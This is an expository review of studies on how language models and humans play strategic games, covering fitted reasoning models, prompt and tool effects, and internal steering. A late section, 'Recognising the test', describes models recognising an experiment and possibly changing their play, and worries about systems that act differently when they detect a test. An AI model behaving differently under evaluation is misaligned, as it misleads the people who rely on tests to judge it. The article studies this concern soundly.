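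People were clearly ahead in the money-request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 is safe, 19 is the best response to 20, 18 is the best response to 19, and so on, so the steps of reasoning are easy to identify. No fixed pair of requests is an equilibrium, so players must randomise. A request of *n* earns an average of *n* plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for *n* + 1. In equilibrium, this average must be 20 for every request that players use. They ask for 20 with probability 5 percent, 19 with 10 percent, 18 with 15 percent, 17 with 20 percent, and 16 and 15 with 25 percent each.

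Most people took two or three steps and asked for 18 or 17. When Kader and Lee fitted the level-k model, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched or exceeded that depth. Many answers from o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 were either the safe 20 or apparently random. Gemini's result also depends on which model is fitted, since the cognitive hierarchy model gives it a τ of only 1. Its answers formed several separate clusters, which that model's Poisson distribution of steps cannot reproduce.

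Two other studies of the guessing game disagree about whether language models reason further than people. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) ran 16 versions of the game based on classic experiments, with 50 answers for each. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of GPT-4o, and found that they systematically played closer to equilibrium than the original participants. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu, 2025) found reasoning depths of only 0 to 1, below those of people. The age of the systems may explain the difference. A version of Lu's paper was already circulating in 2024, and the oldest systems in Kader and Lee's experiment also tended to do worst.

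All five of Alekseenko and colleagues' language models missed the solution when there were only two players. With two players and a multiplier below 1, the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 is never worse than choosing another number, whatever the opponent does. People miss it too. In a 2008 experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel, 10 percent of students and 37 percent of an audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0. But o1-preview played this version almost perfectly in Kader and Lee's experiment, so not all language models fail at it.

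Guesses based on more levels of reasoning are also often worse. Against Nagel's players, a level-2 guess of 22 would have come close to the winning number and beaten a level-4 guess of 10. Alekseenko and colleagues found that language models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. When the opponents are people, this usually overestimates them, so a model's high estimated level partly reflects that error.

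### Programs evolved to predict each player

These studies all chose a model of human reasoning in advance and fitted its parameters to the behaviour of language models. Fitting produces parameter values even if language models reason in some other way. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by searching from scratch for a model of each kind of player.

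The game was rock-paper-scissors, played for 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, or bots. In equilibrium a player chooses each move a third of the time, but doing so gives up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, such as going from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The other eight predicted the player's next move from patterns in earlier moves and played whatever would beat it.

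The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made about 129,000 choices. In November and December 2025, Wang and colleagues had four language models each play 20 games against every bot: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open-weight model. Before each move, the language model received the rules and the full history of the game.

The two Gemini systems and GPT-5.1 won more often against the rule-following bots than people did. They found the bots' patterns sooner, although people who kept playing eventually won at a similar rate. GPT-OSS-120B won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it handled the growing game history badly.

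The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated revision. It starts with a program that gives every move a probability of one third, which is the equilibrium. A language model rewrites the program, and AlphaEvolve fits the new version's parameters to some of the games, then scores it on how well it predicts others and how simple it is. The best programs go back to the language model for further changes. Wang and colleagues ran this search separately for people and for each of the four language models, using half of the games and keeping the other half for the final comparison.

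They compared the resulting programs with Nash equilibrium, a neural network, and a human learning model based on experience-weighted attraction. The programs, the neural network, and the learning model all predicted every kind of player better than equilibrium did. The evolved programs predicted all four language models better than the human learning model did, and they did at least as well as the neural network.

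The human learning model did worse than an evolved program when the players were people as well as when they were language models, so its results don't show that theories of human learning fail for language models in particular. It may have done worse partly because the version that Wang and colleagues built keeps a separate set of scores for each of the 81 combinations of both players' last two moves. In a game of 300 rounds, each combination comes up fewer than four times on average, so the model has little chance to learn. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about theories of human learning in general.

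The better evidence comes from swapping the evolved programs between players. For each player, the researchers took the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one, refitted its parameters to the other players and measured how well it predicted them. The program evolved for people predicted each language model significantly worse than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs predicted people worse than the human program did. The programs for the two Gemini systems and GPT-5.1 were almost interchangeable.

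This may be because all the programs keep one record of how well the player's own moves have worked and another of what the opponent tends to do.

| Program evolved for | Record of the opponent | Record of own payoffs | Uses missed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | How often it plays each move | For each pair of last moves | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Which move follows each move | For each pair of last moves | Yes |
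| GPT-5.1 | Which move follows each sequence of two | For each pair of last moves | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-120B | How often it plays each move | Overall | Yes |

Suppose the bot cycles from rock to paper to scissors. It plays each move about a third of the time, so a player who counts only frequencies learns nothing from them. The human program can still learn to win from its record of payoffs, by finding that scissors tends to win after the bot has played rock. But it learns slowly because it has 27 entries to fill, one for each of three replies to nine possible pairs of last moves. After 30 rounds, it has about one observation per entry. By then, a player who records which move follows which has seen what comes after rock about ten times. This fits the finding that the two Gemini systems and GPT-5.1 reached a high win rate sooner.

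Wang and colleagues attribute the language models' success to this more detailed record of the opponent. It can't be the only difference from people, because the program for GPT-OSS-120B records the opponent in the same simple way as the human program, which nevertheless predicted GPT-OSS-120B poorly. Another difference may be that language models learn from missed payoffs, meaning what their other moves would have earned. All four programs for language models do this, and the human program does not. That is a little surprising, since missed payoffs seem to matter a good deal when people play the guessing game repeatedly.

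The more detailed record doesn't make the language models deeper reasoners in the level-k sense. Every program predicts the opponent without considering that the opponent may be predicting the player, so all of them are level-1 players. Reasoning one step further would help against an adaptive bot. If the bot expects rock, it will play paper, so a player who foresees this can win with scissors. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people won less often than they would have by choosing at random, and the Gemini systems and GPT-5.1 did only slightly better than random.

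The account of what each player tracks depends on one selected program per player. Wang and colleagues checked that most of the other good programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro also record the opponent's behaviour, but they did not check whether those programs record it in the same detail. The human program also describes the average behaviour of 411 people, most of whom played only one game, while each language model's program describes a single system. Some people may have tracked sequences as closely as GPT-5.1 did, but the average would not show it.

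Because the researchers refitted the parameters each time they exchanged programs, they tested only the form of the models. An analyst who took both the form and the parameter values from human data would probably do worse. The study also covers a single game, whereas Wright and Leyton-Brown judged models by how well they predicted games left out of the fitting. The closest test in this study used a version of the game with all the payoffs multiplied by ten. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the typical choice a probability of about 0.49 in the original game and 0.46 in this version. Random guessing would give 0.33, so the program lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing after a change that should not matter to a rational player.

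### Whether more capable systems play closer to equilibrium

If language models became more rational as they improved, a forecaster could stop fitting models to their behaviour and wait for equilibrium predictions to become accurate. The guessing games partly support this idea, since systems with reasoning turned on usually played closer to equilibrium than those without it. Games that reward cooperation give mixed evidence.

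In Jia and colleagues' three versions of a game like the stag hunt, estimates of τ were between 3.5 and 4.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and 0.2, 0.0 and 1.1 for DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning. The two reasoning systems evidently made the same choice nearly every time. But the stag hunt has more than one equilibrium, so a forecaster could not tell from a trend towards equilibrium which one to expect. In the truncated QRE model, a high τ means favouring whichever action does better against a random partner. With Hillas and Kohlberg's payoffs, that action is hunting hare, which leaves both players worse off than if both hunted stag.

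In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimates for OpenAI's o3-mini, between 2.9 and 3.9, fit a player who defects almost every time, as equilibrium requires. Those for o1, which OpenAI released within months of o3-mini, fit a player who defects little more than half the time in two of the three versions. If capability alone determined how close a system came to equilibrium, the two should not have differed so much. Size does not explain the pattern either, since Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had a lower τ than the version with 8 billion in most of the 13 games.

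A low τ doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning. A player who cooperates because she expects her opponent to reason as she does gets the same estimate as one who tosses a coin. In symmetric matching pennies, a competitive game, the equilibrium is to choose at random, so a perfect equilibrium player would get a τ of zero.

People did better than language models in the most recent comparison of the two. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments in a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the one who wins more states wins the match. The game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies, and a good plan depends on what the other entrants are likely to do. More than 200 people entered in the autumn of 2025, and each strategy played every other one.

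People took all of the top ten places, both when a few popular language models entered and when the organisers matched the number of language-model strategies to the number of human ones. If the two groups had been equally good, the chance of the second result would have been less than one in a thousand, but this figure assumes that the strategies were independent, and those from the same few language models hardly are. Many of the leading human strategies put 21 trips into several states, just enough to beat anyone who chose the round number 20. The language models' strategies were simpler and more stereotyped. Dagaev and colleagues found that reasoning helped only at the right depth, and that going further gave no clear advantage over simple strategies. The human entrants were volunteers, many with technical training, so the result may not extend to people in general.

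No system named in these studies is newer than GPT-5.1, and developers have since released several generations. Later systems may well do better at Colonel Blotto and at guessing games with unusual multipliers, but this could support one part of normative theory and count against another. In rock-paper-scissors, the more capable language models won by departing from the equilibrium strategy, because the bots were predictable. A system that improved in the same way at the guessing game would choose about 25 against Nagel's players, not the equilibrium choice of 0. Both results would be evidence for choosing the best response to a well-founded forecast, as Kadane and Larkey recommended, and against using equilibrium to predict how a capable system plays against a weaker opponent.

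Equilibrium is more likely to describe how such systems play when they play one another. Kader and Lee had groups of 11 copies of the same language model play the guessing game for ten rounds and told them the average after each one. Every system except Gemini 1.5 Flash ended at or near equilibrium, even with the multiplier of 4/3, where they had failed to reach it at first. People also approach equilibrium when they repeat this game. The normative tradition faces a harder problem when copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If more capable systems learned to cooperate with their own copies, evidential decision theorists would call this rational, while causal decision theorists would call it a mistake.

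## Whether a model fitted to a language model holds when its prompt, tools or version change

An adviser can fit a model of reasoning to a language model much more easily than to a person, but the fit may not last. The language model's owner can rewrite its prompt or add a tool, and its developer can replace it with a new version, all without changing anyone's payoffs. Equilibrium predicts the same play before and after such changes, but a fitted model will keep predicting well only if its parameters describe something the change did not affect.

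### Six language models in asymmetric matching pennies

Foster tested changes to the prompt and tools in the game that Goeree and Holt gave their students. Row's prize at Top-Left was two, four or eight times a base prize, and every other prize was either the base prize or twice that. At eight times, the payoffs have the same proportions as those in the 320-cent game.

Three of the six language models had published parameters and ran on Foster's own hardware: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The other three were commercial systems: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each decision began a new conversation. The prompt described a single choice against "another participant" for imaginary dollars and didn't mention equilibrium or random choice. Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, varying the letters that stood for the actions and which action came first.

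With reasoning on, all six models showed the own-payoff effect. When the prize was highest, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, much like the students. They differed more when playing as Column. Haiku chose Left 17 percent of the time and Gemma 15 percent, close to the students' 16 percent, while Gemini never chose it and Nemotron chose it 47 percent of the time.

Foster read 68 of the replies closely. All 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku calculated the equilibrium probabilities, with a few errors, and then argued for one action. One Gemma reply noted that equilibrium would mean flipping a coin, but said it had to pick one and chose Top. Gemma and Haiku chose Left at rates that look close to equilibrium, but these rates combine replies that chose Right because equilibrium gives it a higher probability with replies that chose Left because it gave the two players more money in total.

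### What a fitted QRE would get wrong

With the lowest prize, the game is symmetric, and Gemma with reasoning on chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Half the prompts listed Top first, so its overall rate of Top was 50 percent, the same as expected from a player choosing at random.

The same thing can happen when the game is not symmetric. With reasoning off, a base prize of $100 and a multiplier of four, Gemma chose Top every time the prompt listed it first and never when the prompt listed it second. Across both orders it chose Top 50 percent of the time, which is the equilibrium rate. As Column, it chose Left 39 percent of the time. The logit QRE that best fits these two rates has λ = 0, which means random choice. It would also predict 50 percent Top at the highest prize, but Gemma chose Top 92 percent of the time there. The fitted model is also wrong about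 every prompt given to Row at the original prize, because the order of the options determined Gemma's choice.

Nemotron's case is different because order affected it mainly when it played Column. With reasoning on, a $100 base prize and the highest multiplier, it chose Left 91 percent of the time when Left came first and 2.5 percent when Left came second, or 46.7 percent overall. As Row, it chose Top 96.7 percent of the time. If an analyst uses the overall rates and assumes that each player knows how often the other chooses each action, Row's choices imply a λ of about 0.012 per dollar and Column's about 0.0014. Nemotron would then seem almost nine times as sensitive to payoffs in the Row role as in the Column role, but the low estimate for Column reflects the effect of order, not careless choice.

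A Row player who relied on the pooled figure would expect Left 47 percent of the time and always choose Top. Against a model whose prompt lists Left second, Top earns an average of $117.50, while Bottom earns $197.50.

Pooling also makes the estimates look too certain. Gemma's 480 replies as Row with reasoning off would give a standard error of about 2 points if they were independent. But they came from 12 prompts, each of which always produced the same answer. If another user's prompt is like a random draw from those 12, the standard error is about 14 points. Researchers can deal with this by treating the prompt as the unit of observation, as Foster did when testing the own-payoff effect, and by including the listing order in the fitted model.

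Changing the stakes mattered less. When the base prize rose tenfold, no language model's average share moved by more than 4.4 points. A λ measured per dollar would have to fall tenfold to fit this, so a λ measured relative to the base prize carries over much better.

### What a random-number tool changes

Foster repeated the experiment after giving each language model a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt let the model choose whether and how to use the tool. The first three columns below cover play as Row at the highest prize with reasoning on. The last two show how much an opponent could gain over its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes. Foster measured this by using half of the replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's action and the other half to score it.

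| | Used the tool | Top without it | Top with it | Opponent's gain without it | Opponent's gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95% | 55% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 97% | 53% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 98% | 58% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55% | 99% | 74% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 99% | 78% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 99.7% | 99% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

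The gains against Haiku and Luna with the tool are too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma used the tool in 98 percent of its decisions when the game was symmetric but rarely at the two higher prizes.

A separate task shows that all six models could use the tool, though they differed in when they did. Foster told each model to choose a letter with a given probability, such as one third, with no game involved. Without the tool, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal, and the others nearly always did. When given the tool, all six used it almost every time, and their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3.

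Fitting a QRE to Haiku's play in both roles at the highest prize gives a best λ, measured per base prize, of about 1.7 without the tool and about 20 with it, although any value above 10 fits its choices with the tool almost as well. This suggests that Haiku became about twelve times as sensitive to payoffs, but the tool only gave it a way to flip a coin. In QRE, a high λ means play close to equilibrium, so an analyst using it would mistake accurate mixing for careful choice.

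A simpler model forecasts behaviour fairly well when the prize changes, but fails for some language models when the tool becomes available. It treats each language model in the Row role as a noisy level-1 player and estimates λ from that player's replies at the middle prize. At the highest prize, its forecasts for five of the six are close to 100 percent Top and within about 5 points of the actual rates. For Gemini, the forecast is 85 percent and the actual rate is 99. With the same estimates of λ, the forecasts for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron are more than 40 points too high once the tool is available.

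Whether a language model can see its earlier choices also matters. In another version of the probability task, the language models made ten decisions in a row, with a record of their earlier ones. When asked to choose each letter half the time, five of them switched letters from one decision to the next 80 to 99 percent of the time. They chose each letter about half the time overall, but an opponent could have predicted most of their moves. A model fitted to separate conversations would miss this pattern.

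### When only the words change

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older language models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. They asked the models for an action without any reasoning, then changed the prompt's wording in steps. The table gives the rate of cooperation.

| Prompt | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
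|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Describes a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same, with rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same, with actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Rescaling doubled every payoff and added one, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. The three larger models kept cooperating until the prompt no longer used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". The smallest defected only when the prompt named the game. A fitted logit response cannot represent the larger models' first three rows. Defecting always has the higher payoff, so the formula predicts less than 50 percent cooperation at any positive λ, and its best fit to a player who always cooperates is λ = 0. That value predicts 50 percent cooperation, which happens to be roughly right after the labels change.

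A new partner also changed how the models played. In the named game, all three larger models stopped cooperating when paired with Llama-3 8B. A prediction based on 100 percent cooperation between copies of the same model would have been badly wrong for these pairings.

The language models' lack of cooperation under neutral labels doesn't mean they had started to play rationally. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and actions called Circle and Square. Qwen2.5 72B played close to an equilibrium in 42 percent of them and Llama-3 70B in none. In the six games with the structure of a social dilemma, the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 percent of the time.

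Translating the prompt can change play too, even when the rules and payoffs stay the same. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that language models chose the always-defect strategy most often when prompted in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. In English and Chinese, they favoured repeating a move that had worked and switching after one that hadn't. The languages came in much the same order for Claude, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o, which the paper interprets as evidence that language matters more than the choice of model. The similar order shows only that the effect has the same direction across these models, but that would still be useful to a forecaster, who might measure the effect of a translation on one system and expect the same direction in another.

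### What researchers can learn from the internals

Researchers can look inside a language model with published parameters for the causes of its choices, which they can't do with a person. The model processes a prompt in layers, and a method called the logit lens converts the state after each layer into the answer the model would give if processing stopped there.

In Llama-3 8B, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that these readings favoured defection for the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95 percent near the end and fell to 39 percent at the last layer. The late rise appeared whenever the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, and disappeared with neutral labels. The researchers could also move the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0 to 92.5 percent by fixing the value of one direction in the internal state at a single layer.

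The evidence doesn't show that a forecaster could read a tendency like this directly and use it to predict how a change of wording would affect play before observing any. When the prompt stopped naming the game, Llama-3 8B's cooperation rose from 2 to 100 percent in a run that always took the model's most likely answer, but the readings stayed almost the same. Part of the mismatch may be because the readings came from prompts in a different format from those used for play.

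Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results contradict their further claim that three of the models rank in the same order by final reading as by play with step-by-step reasoning. Llama-3 70B had the highest final reading for cooperation, 82 percent, yet with step-by-step reasoning it defected almost every time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos seem to have taken a distance of zero from equilibrium to mean full cooperation, when in this game it means full defection.

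Adjusting an internal direction to control a choice has worked in only one small language model. Extracting the direction again from new prompts produced a different one that hardly affected the choice. Access to internals has therefore given strong control over one system's choice in one game, but it has not yet produced a forecast that an adviser could use.

### Size, training and compression

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) separates several things that usually change together when a developer releases a new version. It is a working draft covering one older model family, Qwen 2.5, but it tests 360 combinations of size, training, compression, sampling temperature and framing.

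One of its two games is a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token put into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. Each player earns the most by contributing nothing. People typically begin by contributing about half, and in the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The language models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size.

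Different settings affected different parts of this behaviour. Further training to follow instructions raised the opening contribution more than any other setting. Size had no clear effect on the opening, but larger versions settled at lower contributions and responded more strongly to what others gave. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter version how much the others had contributed, it adjusted its own contribution about as much as people do. An analyst who summarised the behaviour with one parameter for depth of reasoning wouldn't know which part an update had changed.

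Compression, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory, had no average effect in the public goods game, and Teo concludes that researchers can mostly ignore it if they hold it constant. But results from the other game, a guessing game with a multiplier of two thirds, are a reason not to carry a fit from one level of compression to another. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 with four bits per parameter, 44.5 with eight and 39 with sixteen. An analyst would take the four-bit version for an equilibrium player and the other two for players who take less than one step of reasoning. Teo calls the four-bit result an artefact of compression, but anyone who plays against that version still faces an opponent that guesses close to 0.

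The largest version guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which is the highest guess left after two rounds of eliminating dominated guesses. A level-k fit would place it below one step of reasoning, although it may have carried out both rounds of elimination.

Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words, is the one setting whose effect an analyst can sometimes calculate. When the system answers with a single letter, its log-odds between two letters are inversely proportional to the temperature. If it chooses one letter 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, it will choose that letter about 88 percent of the time at 1. The analyst can convert a λ fitted to one prompt in the same way. When the system reasons before answering, randomness enters through every word of the reasoning, so this formula does not apply.

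Raising a language model's temperature doesn't make its guesses vary the way a human population's do. Teo found that it spread the guesses around a single point, whereas people's guesses cluster around several. Mixing model versions and settings came closer to the human spread.

Newer models may respond to information that older ones ignored. In Teo's experiments, even the largest Qwen 2.5 model almost never reduced its contribution in an announced final round. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini in a game in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack. When the agents didn't know how long the game would last, 65 percent of games ended in an attack. When the prompt told them it would last exactly ten periods, every game did. The games differ, so the comparison is loose, but an analyst who had estimated from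 Qwen 2.5 that a known ending makes no difference would have been wrong about these four models.

Chupilkin's results also suggest that the direction of an effect might carry over from one system to another. The four systems attacked at very different rates in the basic game, but each responded in the same direction when the game changed. Adding a third agent raised the overall rate of conflict to 81 percent, and letting agents exchange messages lowered it to 42.5 percent. A forecaster could take the direction of such effects from older systems and measure the attack rate in the basic game again for each new one. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the sizes of the effects would hold under a different prompt.

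### Prompts tuned on one game and tested on others

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, offer the best evidence that a fit involving a language model can carry over to new situations. They used GPT-4o to predict people's behaviour, starting with the money-request game, in which a player earns a bonus by asking for exactly one less than the other player. Without further instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 percent of its replies, while most people asked for 17 or 18.

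Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which described a person who takes a certain number of steps of reasoning. They then chose the mixture of prompts whose combined answers best matched those of 108 students. About 47 percent of the weight went to a prompt for someone who varies between one and three steps, and 34 percent to one for someone who varies between none and five. The mixture reduced the prediction error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, from 2.7 to 0.3.

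They showed that a good fit alone proves little, since ten other prompts, each telling GPT-4o always to pick a particular number, could match the students perfectly. They therefore tested the mixtures on two variants of the game with different payoffs, where people had played differently. The mixture based on steps of reasoning reduced the error by 84 and 71 percent compared with GPT-4o without instructions. The fixed-number prompts and a mixture based on historical figures, which had put 89 percent of its weight on Julius Caesar, both did worse than GPT-4o without instructions.

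Next, Manning and Horton defined a population of 883,320 new games and drew 1,500 at random for 4,500 people to play. In the average game, the tuned prompts gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions did, 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy did and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium did. Equilibrium seems to have predicted choices slightly better than the cognitive hierarchy, perhaps because many of the games had an action that was best whatever the other player did.

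This method uses theory to limit the prompts, data to set their weights, and new games to test whether the result can be trusted. Because the games were a random sample, the accuracy estimate applies to the whole population of 883,320 games, but not to games outside it. Manning and Horton also suggest that such agents are less vulnerable, or even immune, to the Lucas critique, because a language model can read new rules and reason about them. That is an advantage over a fixed λ, but the prompt weights still come from one game and could change with the rules.

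GPT-4o made every prediction, so the study doesn't show that the same weights would work with another language model. The weights depend on how GPT-4o responds to being told it is a "2-level thinker", and its successor may respond differently.

### Recognising the test

A language model may have read about an experiment during training, so Foster searched the replies, or the provider's summaries of them, for the names Goeree and Holt. The other five language models almost never mentioned either name. Gemini did so in up to 42 percent of replies in one version of the game, although the prompt named neither the game nor its authors. In that version, with the middle prize, Gemini as Row also chose Top far less often than the others. Recognising the experiment may have changed Gemini's play, but the ten Row replies that Foster read closely can't show whether it did. Two of them named the study,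 and one of those chose Top and the other Bottom.

A language model may recall a game from its training, which can distort a fit in either direction. Llama-3 8B looked rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma only when the prompt named the game. Language models did well in the guessing game until the multiplier changed, and Kader and Lee suspected that training explained the earlier success. An analyst can guard against this by changing the game's payoffs, names and story.

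It is harder to deal with a language model that behaves differently because it detects a test, even one it has never seen. Foster's prompt began by telling the system that it was taking part in a decision-making study, as a prompt for human subjects would, but a company's bidding agent will not be told this. None of these experiments measured the effect of telling the system, so nobody knows how far their estimates apply to one that treats its task as real.

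### What an adviser can do about it

Even so, an adviser can test a language model in ways she could not test a person. She can run an exact copy of the opponent thousands of times, and she can give two copies prompts that differ by one word, whereas a person would remember the first prompt. She also may not need much data, since five replies per prompt were enough for Foster's simulated opponent to gain 16 to 26 percent against the commercial systems without the tool.

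No study described here fitted a model of reasoning to one version of a language model and then used the same parameters to predict the next version's behaviour. Wang and colleagues came closest when they exchanged programs between language models, but they refitted the parameters each time. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to measure again after every update. The adviser can adapt Manning and Horton's method by listing the prompts and tools her opponent could plausibly have, drawing some at random, and checking her fitted model on them.

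She can copy a rival's prompt and tools only if she knows what they are, and a rival will usually hide them. How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose she advises a player who faces Haiku at the highest prize and doesn't know whether it has the random-number tool. If Haiku is Row, it plays Top 95 percent of the time without the tool and 55 percent with it, and Right is the better reply either way. If Haiku is Column, it plays Left 16.7 percent of the time without the tool and 10.6 percent with it. Top is the better reply if Haiku plays Left more than 12.5 percent of the time, and Bottom is better if it plays Left less often than that, so she should recommend Top unless she is at least 69 percent sure that Haiku has the tool. That 69 percent threshold is uncertain, because with 360 replies Foster couldn't distinguish 10.6 percent from 12.5.
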